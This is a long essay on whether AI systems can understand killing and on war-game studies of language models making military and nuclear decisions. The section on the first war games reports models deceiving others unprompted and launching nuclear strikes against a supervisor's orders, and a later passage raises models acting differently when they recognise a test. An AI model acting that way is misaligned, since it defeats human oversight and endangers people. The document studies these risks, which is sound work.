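On one view, to understand a word is to connect it with the things it refers to. In John Searle's classic Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes back answers that a native speaker finds sensible. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding, because the man does nothing but run a program and understands neither the questions nor the answers. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand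 Chinese even if he doesn't.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of what we may fairly attribute to such systems, retells their story. A very intelligent octopus eavesdrops on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of the pair. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages.

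If Bender and Koller are right, a model trained only on text could discuss the killing of children at length without connecting the word "child" to any child. A perception model has the connection that the text model lacks, because its output for "person" rises when a person comes into view. But it does not link "person" to being alive, having a family or being able to die. A burglar alarm also responds to burglars without understanding what they are, so a connection to the world is at most one part of understanding.

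The octopus argument is weaker for language models of 2026 than for earlier ones, because many now take in images as well as text. It also rests on a disputed theory of meaning. Freire and colleagues contrast that theory with *conceptual role semantics*, which locates a word's meaning in the inferences it supports. For instance, calling something a dog supports the inference that it is an animal. On this theory, a model that reliably gets from "he was killed" to "his daughter will grow up without him" grasps part of what "killed" means. Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory fits language models, because their processing does not much resemble the inferences it describes.

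### Looking inside the model

Fluent answers are compatible with both views, so interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model as it produces them. In the best-known experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They found that the model's internal states encoded the board position, and when they altered this encoded position, the model's predictions changed too. Gurnee and Tegmark later found internal representations of space and time in Meta's Llama-2 language models.

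These results count against the simplest reading of the octopus story, because a model can pick up some of the structure of the world from sequences of symbols alone. With a planning model, we would want to know whether it encodes that there are children on the bus, and whether that encoding causes the plan to change.

Freire and colleagues explain why such evidence is hard to get. A researcher may be able to find a fact in a model's internal states even though the model doesn't use it. Some models fail tasks although they encode the information they need. Two models can also have very similar internal patterns while responding to different properties of the input. Altering the internal states, as Li and colleagues did, is a good way to test whether a model uses the information in them. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the researchers knew exactly what a changed board should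 look like. Nobody can specify as exactly what to change in a model to remove the concept of "excessive harm to civilians", and then check that its plans get worse in the way they should.

An officer might ask the model whether it took the children into account, but research on introspection suggests not relying on the answer. In work that Fenoglio discusses, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal states and tested whether the model's self-reports reflected the change. He found some limited, functional introspective awareness, but it was highly unreliable and varied with the context. So if a planning model outputs "I gave great weight to the children", that is weak evidence that the children affected the plan.

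The claim that a perception model does not understand death is about as certain as any in this debate. Such a model learns only what helps it tell its labels apart, and no label depends on what a person loses by dying, so nothing in training would have led the model to represent that loss.

### What moral understanding requires

A hired killer may know what death is and what it does to a family. To exclude him as well as the machine, the argument must require the decider to understand why killing is wrong in some cases and permitted in others.

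The philosopher Alison Hills has given the most influential account of this. She distinguishes moral understanding from moral knowledge. You can know that eating meat is wrong because a wise friend told you so, without understanding why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she explains understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that it would be wrong to attack a certain bus because it is carrying civilians. Someone who understands why it would be wrong can, in the right circumstances:

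- follow another person's explanation of why the attack would be wrong
- explain it in their own words
- conclude that the attack would be wrong on learning that the bus is carrying civilians
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example when the passengers are soldiers who have surrendered
- give the right explanation on learning that the attack would be wrong
- give the right explanation in a similar case

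A perception model has none of these abilities. People supplied all its labels, so it resembles the person who relies on the wise friend, but it has not even learned that anything is wrong. A language model writes text that appears to show all six abilities, at least in familiar cases. Anyone who accepts Hills's list but denies that language models have moral understanding must find cases where they fail, or explain why writing a correct explanation isn't the same as being able to give one.

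*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses the view that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it in their own moral judgements, instead of relying on someone else's word. If that is right, an officer who accepts a planning model's verdict on trust is doing something questionable even when the verdict is correct.

### Right answers and right grounds

Most tests of models' moral abilities provide little evidence about whether models have the abilities on Hills's list. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field puts too much weight on whether a model's verdicts match human ones and too little on the quality of its reasoning. A model can match the human verdict on a famous dilemma because its training data contained hundreds of discussions of it.

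*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, distinguishes *moral performance*, producing morally acceptable outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Its central concern is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any understanding, which it calls the *facsimile problem*. It also raises two other difficulties. The first is that moral decisions depend on many considerations whose relevance changes with the context. For example, a vehicle's colour usually doesn't matter, but a red cross on its roof does. The second is that a model used worldwide has to deal with its users' moral disagreements. Freire and colleagues point out that the same model can give answers from several incompatible moral outlooks, so an officer might get a different verdict by rewording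 the question.

The paper proposes adversarial tests to expose imitation and confirmatory tests to find positive signs of competence. It does not certify any existing model. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the team wanted to "pump the brakes" on talk of moral expertise in models. The co-authors also argued that the reasons behind a model's answers matter in practice, because competence is probably the best evidence that the model will keep behaving well at scale. No test can include every road, bus and crowd that a weapon will encounter. We have much more reason to expect a model to get new cases right if it got the test cases right for the right reasons than if it did so by imitation.

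Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran a test of roughly this kind in *Discerning What Matters*. They scored models on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when important information is missing. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models did better than lay people on the usual short stories, in which the author has already picked out what matters. When Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones in new scenarios, several models did worse than the lay people. This is discouraging for military use, because no one on a battlefield picks out the relevant facts in advance.

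Newer evidence is more favourable, though it measures only how stable models' answers are. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gave eight models moral cases and then made morally irrelevant changes to them. The changes affected how many features the models listed but left the moral content much the same, which the paper interprets optimistically. Stability is necessary for moral competence but not sufficient, since a model that always overlooks the presence of children is also stable. Two months later, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) concluded the opposite, that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Researchers disagree partly because they have not settled what moral competence is.

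On present evidence, then, language models show much of what Hills describes when someone has simplified the case for them, but show less of it, or show it less reliably, otherwise. These studies also score what models write, not what they do when they control forces in a simulated war.

### Knowing death as a mortal being

Some philosophers think Hills's list leaves out something important. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that her account can't explain why first-personal experience matters so much for moral understanding. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* calls accounts like hers "intellectualist" and argues that moral understanding has a second component besides grasping reasons.

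This is closer to what Schwarz and Renic mean. A woman who has buried her brother seems to understand something about killing that no casualty report contains, and a model has no such experience. It also can't die the way she can, since its developer can copy its parameters and run them again next year.

It is unclear how much experience the objection requires. A nineteen-year-old recruit may never have lost anyone close, and nobody alive has experienced their own death, but the recruit does feel fear, pain and attachment to other people. The objection therefore seems to require the capacity to feel, which most experts doubt current models have. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median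 probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

The disagreement about future systems stems from a disagreement about consciousness. If consciousness depends on how a system is organised, as functionalists believe, then an artificial system with the right organisation could have it. If it depends on biology, as Searle believed, then a better program alone won't make a system conscious. A model's descriptions of dread or grief can't settle whether it is conscious, because a model trained on human writing would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

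It is also unclear whether understanding killing requires feeling or is only helped by it. A judge who has never been to prison can understand why it is terrible to lock up an innocent person. She might understand it better if she had been a prisoner, but we do not require that of judges. Defenders of the mortality requirement would answer that she can at least imagine prison, because she has felt fear and boredom elsewhere. That is a fair answer, and if it is right, language models do not qualify unless they have experiences of some kind.

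### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Even if a model does not understand what killing means, an argument is still needed for why using it would be wrong when it strikes the right targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two such arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, and they intend both to hold however good the technology becomes.

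The first argument is that a machine can't exercise moral judgement because it follows instructions, and nobody can write moral judgement down as an exhaustive list of principles. They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the second premise. McDowell argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even John Stuart Mill, who had a general principle, thought that every rule of conduct must have exceptions.

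The rule "Never attack a vehicle with a civilian in it" would protect an ammunition lorry with a civilian driver. Adding "unless the military advantage is great enough" doesn't solve the problem, because deciding what counts as enough takes the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

The weak point is the claim about machines. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a commentary on the paper, points out that a model could infer moral principles from sample cases, much as a perception model learns its target profile. In 2015 this was mostly hypothetical, but today's language models are trained in this way, and nobody has written a moral code for them that covers every case. Every step of their computation follows an instruction, but these are instructions for arithmetic, and McDowell's point was about moral rules. Similarly, a person's brain presumably obeys physical laws that we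 could in principle write down, but this doesn't show that the person judges by a moral code.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claimed that their conclusion held for all future AI, but they had in mind narrow weapons that could neither play chess nor pass for a human in conversation. Their argument still works against such weapons. A perception model's labels and threshold are a very crude set of rules, which will fail in exceptional cases that its makers did not foresee. Schieman observes that rules range from a computer instruction that leaves nothing to interpretation to "treat people with respect", which applies to countless situations, and that the laws of war fall somewhere between. Soldiers handle that range largely by intuition, which engineers find very hard to reproduce.

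### A perfect imitator

The second argument from Purves and colleagues applies even to a weapon that perfectly imitates how a wise and decent soldier would act. They say that such a weapon still wouldn't act *for* moral reasons, and that this is a moral defect in using it.

Purves and colleagues hold that to act for a reason, you must take something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon takes this to mean having something like a belief that the consideration counts in favour of the act. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration must strike you as salient when you think about what to do. Purves and colleagues deny that AI can do either. They explicitly disagree with Sparrow, who assumed that a future weapon would have beliefs, desires and values of some sort.

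Purves and colleagues support the claim that reasons matter with examples of soldiers. A racist might enlist because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. A sociopath might be incapable of caring about moral considerations at all. Either could kill only legitimate targets throughout a war, but most of us would be uneasy about sending them. We would be even more uneasy if the army recruited such people as a matter of policy, and relying on autonomous weapons would also be a policy. They connect this unease with the demand of just war theory, which goes back to Augustine, that those who fight should have the right intention. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* finds in Hills the similar idea that someone who grasps why an act is right can do it *because* it is right, and not merely in line with duty.

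Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon's lack of moral reasons always counts against it, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection. They accept the odd consequence that a "smart" mine that could tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the smart mine chooses its victims, and it does so without the right reasons. They grant that its ability to spare children would still be a moral improvement.

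Others reject the argument altogether. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send a machine than real soldiers, because a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons and soldiers are only likely to act for the right ones. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable because of their reasons, and the lives that machines might save could outweigh even that advantage. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that Purves and colleagues' argument is unsound.

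### The gunner, the hater and the better machine

A gunner who fires at coordinates read out to him never learns whom he kills. If a person who kills must grasp what is lost in that particular death, the gunner fails the test, and so do most artillery crews of the last century. Heller makes a similar point with "reconnaissance by fire", in which troops shoot at an area without having identified anyone in it. Schwarz and Renic answer that knowing about the target is different from understanding what it means to kill someone. The gunner lacks the knowledge but has the understanding, which an autonomous weapon lacks.

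This answer protects the gunner, but it may also protect the officer who launches an autonomous weapon. She too knows what it means to kill, and she knows that somebody on that road will probably die. If the gunner's general understanding is enough, it is not obvious why hers isn't. Schwarz and Renic would say that setting parameters in advance is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment. That's true, but the difference is in timing and information, not in whether the machine understands anything. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who made the right-reasons argument, later acknowledged with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon should be morally much different from being killed by a human combatant. One possible explanation is that such a killing violates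 the victim's dignity.

A different problem arises with a soldier who hates the enemy, lawfully shoots an armed combatant in battle, and enjoys it. He understands what his victim is losing, and that is part of his pleasure, so understanding doesn't guarantee decent motives. Yet if a comrade without hatred would have been right to take the same shot, it seems strange to say that he should have held his fire. His motive, which the machine doesn't have, reflects badly on him and gives his commander a reason to watch him closely, particularly around prisoners. If we assume that he will never harm a prisoner, much of the reason for keeping him out of the army disappears, though perhaps not all of it.

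The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Purves and colleagues want. Acting for the right reasons matters when we judge soldiers and predict what they will do, but it is much less clear that an otherwise justified killing becomes wrong without those reasons.

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* compares a hypothetical soldier, who is morally sensitive but slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier makes 20 wrongful strikes and the machine makes 5. Someone who insists on the soldier has to tell the victims of the 15 additional strikes that they are dying so that a being with moral understanding can make the decision. Purves and colleagues allow mistakes to outweigh reasons, so they would presumably choose the machine at some ratio of errors, but they don't say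 which one.

Supporters of these weapons think machines have a low standard to meet. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets that standard at the average human soldier. It cites a US Army study from the Iraq war and calls the number of war crimes that American troops admitted committing or had seen without reporting "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the same study to argue that machines, which have no fear or anger, could follow the law more consistently than humans. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) claims only that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing the weapons and not to ban them now.

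But the 5% figure is hypothetical, and Schwarz and Renic insist on comparing soldiers with the systems that armies actually build, which they expect to suffer from incomplete and poor-quality data. They describe human reviewers who approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Comparing percentages also overlooks that a fault in a model recurs in every weapon that carries a copy of it, while a tired soldier's error is usually his own. The example of a better machine therefore refutes the claim that understanding is always required, but it does not show that any existing machine is better than a soldier.

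### What greater capability would change

More capable models most weaken the parts of the argument that rest on the octopus thought experiment and the uncodifiable moral code. Models that take in images have some connection to the world, and models that learn from examples don't need anyone to write down a moral code. Weak performance in unfamiliar cases is a good reason not to rely on current models, but it is an empirical reason and could disappear. The facsimile problem will last longer. As models get better at moral talk, it becomes harder to find a case that exposes imitation, so we may learn nothing more about the basis of a model's answers from higher test scores. The argument therefore supports waiting until someone can demonstrate that a model is competent, rather than a permanent ban.

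The mortality requirement and the right-reasons argument can hold however capable the machine becomes, because neither is about performance. But both rest on claims about consciousness and motive that many philosophers reject and that the use of artillery already calls into question. Purves and colleagues themselves accept that both arguments are outweighed if the machine saves enough lives.

A better language model at headquarters doesn't change the perception model in a drone, which still has no grasp of death on any of these accounts except the one that would also credit a burglar alarm with it. Whether the understanding of the people around the drone can make up for this depends partly on whether they can still intervene. A gunner who hears that a school bus has reached the crossroads can stop firing. An officer who released a weapon two hours ago and can no longer reach it understands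 just as well what a bus full of children is, but she can't stop the attack.

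## How language models behave in tests of military decisions

A planning model at headquarters would propose targets, receive news of what the enemy did, and propose again. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what actions the models propose. In these studies, saying that a model "chose" to bomb a hospital means that its output named that action from a list. The results don't apply to the perception model inside a drone.

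### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. Models ran eight invented countries and picked actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but most of the models showed rare, sudden violent or nuclear escalation.

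In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a short war game between the United States and China. Models and humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just asked what the team would do. Models that were told the players' backgrounds and preferences still did not reproduce the differences between players.

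The models in both studies are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The later models also took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

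### Choosing targets in an air war

These studies measured escalation, which is different from breaking the law of war. A country can escalate by bombing only airbases, or break the law in a very small war by bombing one school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's set-up to measure which targets the models attack.

In Drinkall's scenario, a country called Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour Eastland, causing more than 400 military and civilian casualties on the first day. Four other countries must respond: Eastland's powerful friend Paxon, two nervous regional powers, and a mediator with almost no army. One model runs all six countries for 14 days. Each day, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30 and may send any number of messages. All countries act at once, and a world model summarises the results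 for the next day.

Fifteen of the 30 actions are strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase or a warship. Five hit *dual-use* targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces: a bridge, a telecoms hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station. The last five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a residential district. Drinkall points out that IHL has no dual-use category. A railway station is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Otherwise, it is a civilian object. He therefore treats strikes on civilian targets as crossing a red line and dual-use strikes as a grey zone that needs careful legal assessment.

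To measure harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average death toll of three of the deadliest recorded attacks on such places between 2015 and 2024. The number is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential district. The idea comes from US military practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

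Drinkall ran the crisis 30 times with each of three models, Meta's LLaMA-3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
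| The same, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 performed worst, striking civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o's number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly from either model's. The models hardly differed on dual-use targets. All three became more destructive as the crisis went on. Across all models, the share of days with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four days to 25.3% in the last five, so a test that stopped after one or two decisions would have missed most of the problem.

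The region mattered much less than the model. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and found no significant regional difference in strikes on civilian targets. Strikes on dual-use targets did vary. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 made 1.82 times as many in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA-3.1 made 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. With ten runs per model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

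Six countries taking three actions a day over 14 days can take up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 used little more than 1% of these to strike civilian targets. Random choices from the list would have produced around 40 such strikes per run, so the models avoided civilian targets strongly but not reliably. This is still a bad result, because the list described the refugee camp strike as "causing extensive civilian harm" and gave no military reason for it, and the models did not have to interpret a blurred image or guess who was inside.

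The harm measure is weaker evidence. The descriptions gave the models no death tolls, so the measure reflects which targets they picked, not how they weighed lives. Because it is an average per strike, a model would score 210 for bombing one hospital and nothing else, but 30 for bombing a hundred railway stations. Strikes on military targets are counted as causing no civilian deaths, even if the target is a command bunker under a housing estate. The value for a hospital is based on three attacks and depends heavily on one with 471 reported deaths; the median is 100. Drinkall asks readers to use the values only to compare models.

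### Why a model cannot break the law of war

The benchmark measures how often a model selects an action that would be unlawful if a person approved it. Drinkall does not say that the models violated IHL in the strict sense. He quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law", so a model can neither obey the law nor break it.

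If a planning model recommends bombing a hospital, an officer who accepts the recommendation may have committed a crime, but if the officer rejects it, as the law requires, nobody has broken any rule. How dangerous the model is therefore depends partly on how often officers reject its bad recommendations, which Drinkall did not test. By the same reasoning, a developer who calls a model "IHL-compliant" can only mean that a person could usually act on its outputs lawfully.

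### Knowing the rules and applying them

Models do well on questions about the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 of them on military rules, including rules of engagement, and their average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the first year of ChatGPT, scored 89.6%. GPT-4o shared first place but struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs, so knowing the rules evidently doesn't ensure that a model applies them when it is running a country at war.

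*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 136 scenarios with legal constraints. None complied fully. The most advanced models occasionally misjudged proportionality when several tactical aims competed, while small models designed to run on local devices made more basic errors. Newer models seem to fail on harder questions than older ones did, which is progress, but mistakes about proportionality are also the hardest for a hurried officer to notice.

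In *WARBENCH*, how often a model refused military prompts was unrelated to how lawfully it acted when it did answer. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, presumably because of filters on sensitive topics, but answered comparable questions about other wars. Refusals were rare in *ARMOR 2025* but tended to concern urgent matters, such as whether the rules allowed soldiers to open fire. A model that refuses an order to bomb a hospital may still suggest bombing it later in a crisis without being asked.

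### Nuclear crises

The most widely reported results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, then publicly announced one action and secretly chose an action that could be the same or different. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers. At the nuclear levels, an accident had a 5–15% chance of replacing the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

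At least one side crossed the threshold Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

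GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look like the safe model. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different ones.

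Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note the headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed such experiments. But Payne's game encouraged players to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats of strategic attack did not have their full effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A human player who wanted to win might not have conceded much either, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

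The headline figure may also overstate the actual use of nuclear weapons. Payne counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the options above that level are worded as threats. The totals also include accidents. His results are more convincing as a comparison between models, since all of them faced the same incentives. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about alliances, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

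Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less aggressive behavior in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which used multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

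Payne's results differ partly because of how he counts. He reports the share of games in which something happened at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). That is still well below 64%, so the rest of the difference must come from the rules, the story, or the way escalation on one turn leads to more on later turns.

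### The same question asked again

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once could not have known that the next answer might be different.

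A language model can give different answers to the same question because it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software then selects among them at random according to those probabilities. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves a good deal to chance. A stricter setting would make answers more repeatable, but the model might just repeat the same mistake. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

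The models' answers also depend on the details of the question. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and the rates of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

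Some of this variation is defensible. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, whereas China has a policy of no first use, which the models mentioned in a quarter of their answers for China. A good adviser would advise the two countries differently. A threat to national survival is also relevant, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily being manipulated. But the answer shouldn't depend on the language of the question or change when the question is repeated. Differences between repeated runs are the clearest evidence of unreliability, because nothing in the situation has changed.

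Role instructions make it even harder to tell which behavior comes from the model itself. Drinkall's briefing describes Oceana as seeing "military dominance as the clearest path to regional security", and he says that such profiles were central to how the countries behaved. He reports results by model and region, so it isn't clear whether Oceana made most of the civilian strikes or the mediator bombed hospitals too. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes its remarks about its own unpredictable bravado, but the briefing for one of the two leaders had used the words "unpredictable" and "bravado". He replies that the models behaved differently from one another whichever side they played, which is a good argument against the claim that the roles explain everything. But some of the quotations still look like a model playing the part it was given.

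### From a simulation to a headquarters

One clear case in these tests, even in an artificial scenario, is enough to show that a model can recommend something unlawful or contradict itself. It is much harder to estimate how often this would happen in a real headquarters, because an army would add its own instructions, documents, software tools and perhaps extra training, and officers would review the output. Any of these could make the results better or worse. Drinkall thinks it plausible that dangerous tendencies survive retraining, but he didn't test a military version. Developers also replace their models within months, so each figure applies to one version.

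The lists of options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the other answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. In the arms-control questions, every time a model rejected the list, it proposed conditional cooperation. Some apparent aggression or stubbornness in forced-choice tests may therefore come from a shortage of sensible options. That shortage can't explain Payne's result, because his models had eight concessions available and used none.

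Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Drinkall tells the model to treat its decisions "as if they carry real world consequences for human lives", but refers to simulated resources in the same sentence and gives the countries invented names. A model that recognises the test might bomb more freely because the situation resembles a game, or behave better because it resembles a safety test. Drinkall, Payne, and Jensen and colleagues did not measure these effects, so we don't know whether either occurs or which is larger.

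The tests also don't show whether a model understands what it recommends. Payne takes the models' written reasoning as evidence that they model their opponents' beliefs and reflect on their own abilities. The reasoning is often shrewd, and he made the models write it before they acted, so it could influence their choices, but it didn't always do so. GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that opponents were exploiting its restraint and then carried on as before. In another game, it described a series of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". This echoes the legal principle of distinction but doesn't show that the model grasped what the strikes would do. Bad choices don't prove a lack of understanding either, since people who understand death have bombed hospitals.

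### What would count in a model's favour

To succeed in these tests, a model would at minimum need a very low rate of unlawful recommendations over many long crises. Thirty runs are far too few to show this. If a model selects no civilian target in 30 runs, its true rate could still be about 10% per run, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs in which the model selects no civilian target, and those runs would have to resemble the crises in which an army means to use the model.

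A model could pass that test by never recommending a strike, so it should also respond to the right facts. Suppose a model proposes destroying a bridge. If the tester adds that refugees are crossing it, the model should withdraw the proposal or suggest waiting. If the tester only changes the name of the river, the proposal should stay the same. If the scenario doesn't specify whether troops are using a railway station, the model should request that information before proposing a strike on it. Drinkall's list of actions didn't include finding out more about a particular target, so a model could not have shown this kind of care even if it was capable of it.

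Finally, the model should do at least as well as the officers who would otherwise make the plan. There is almost no evidence on this. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, but only in one short game and with models that are now obsolete. Drinkall and Payne had no human participants. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios by Jensen and colleagues and judged all of those valid, but did not answer them. The researchers explain that experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed many of them, from varied backgrounds.

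We can't tell whether 43% agreement is poor, because nobody in these studies asked an officer the same nuclear question in five different weeks. Humans may also do badly in artificial games. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI cites a 2021 study which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Drinkall suggests this may be because abstract games hide the harm a decision does to people. Officers choosing from his list of 30 actions might also have bombed a few railway stations, though perhaps not the refugee camp.

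## Telling civilians from combatants and weighing civilian deaths

Drinkall gave the models a list of actions that identified which targets were civilian. On a battlefield, a person or a machine has to work this out from sensor data, and then someone has to judge whether the attack is worth the civilian deaths it may cause.

A weapon could strike only lawful targets without understanding the law if its sensors could reliably measure some feature that marks them. A smoke alarm detects most fires in this way, because fire nearly always produces smoke. An enemy submarine has a distinctive sound and shape. It is much less clear that any such feature marks a person as a lawful target, or that a measurement could show whether destroying a bridge is worth four civilian lives.

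### What makes a person a lawful target

The principle of distinction lets an army attack enemy soldiers even while they sleep or cook, but not once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness, capture or surrender. Uniforms help to tell soldiers from civilians, but they don't show whether a soldier is *hors de combat*, and fighters in many wars never wear them.

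The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it for personal gain, the law still protects him from attack. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. The theft would look the same on camera in both cases, and a sharper image would not help because the difference lies in his purpose. A guard who knows the man, or has heard that the enemy is short of rifles, might make a good guess about that purpose.

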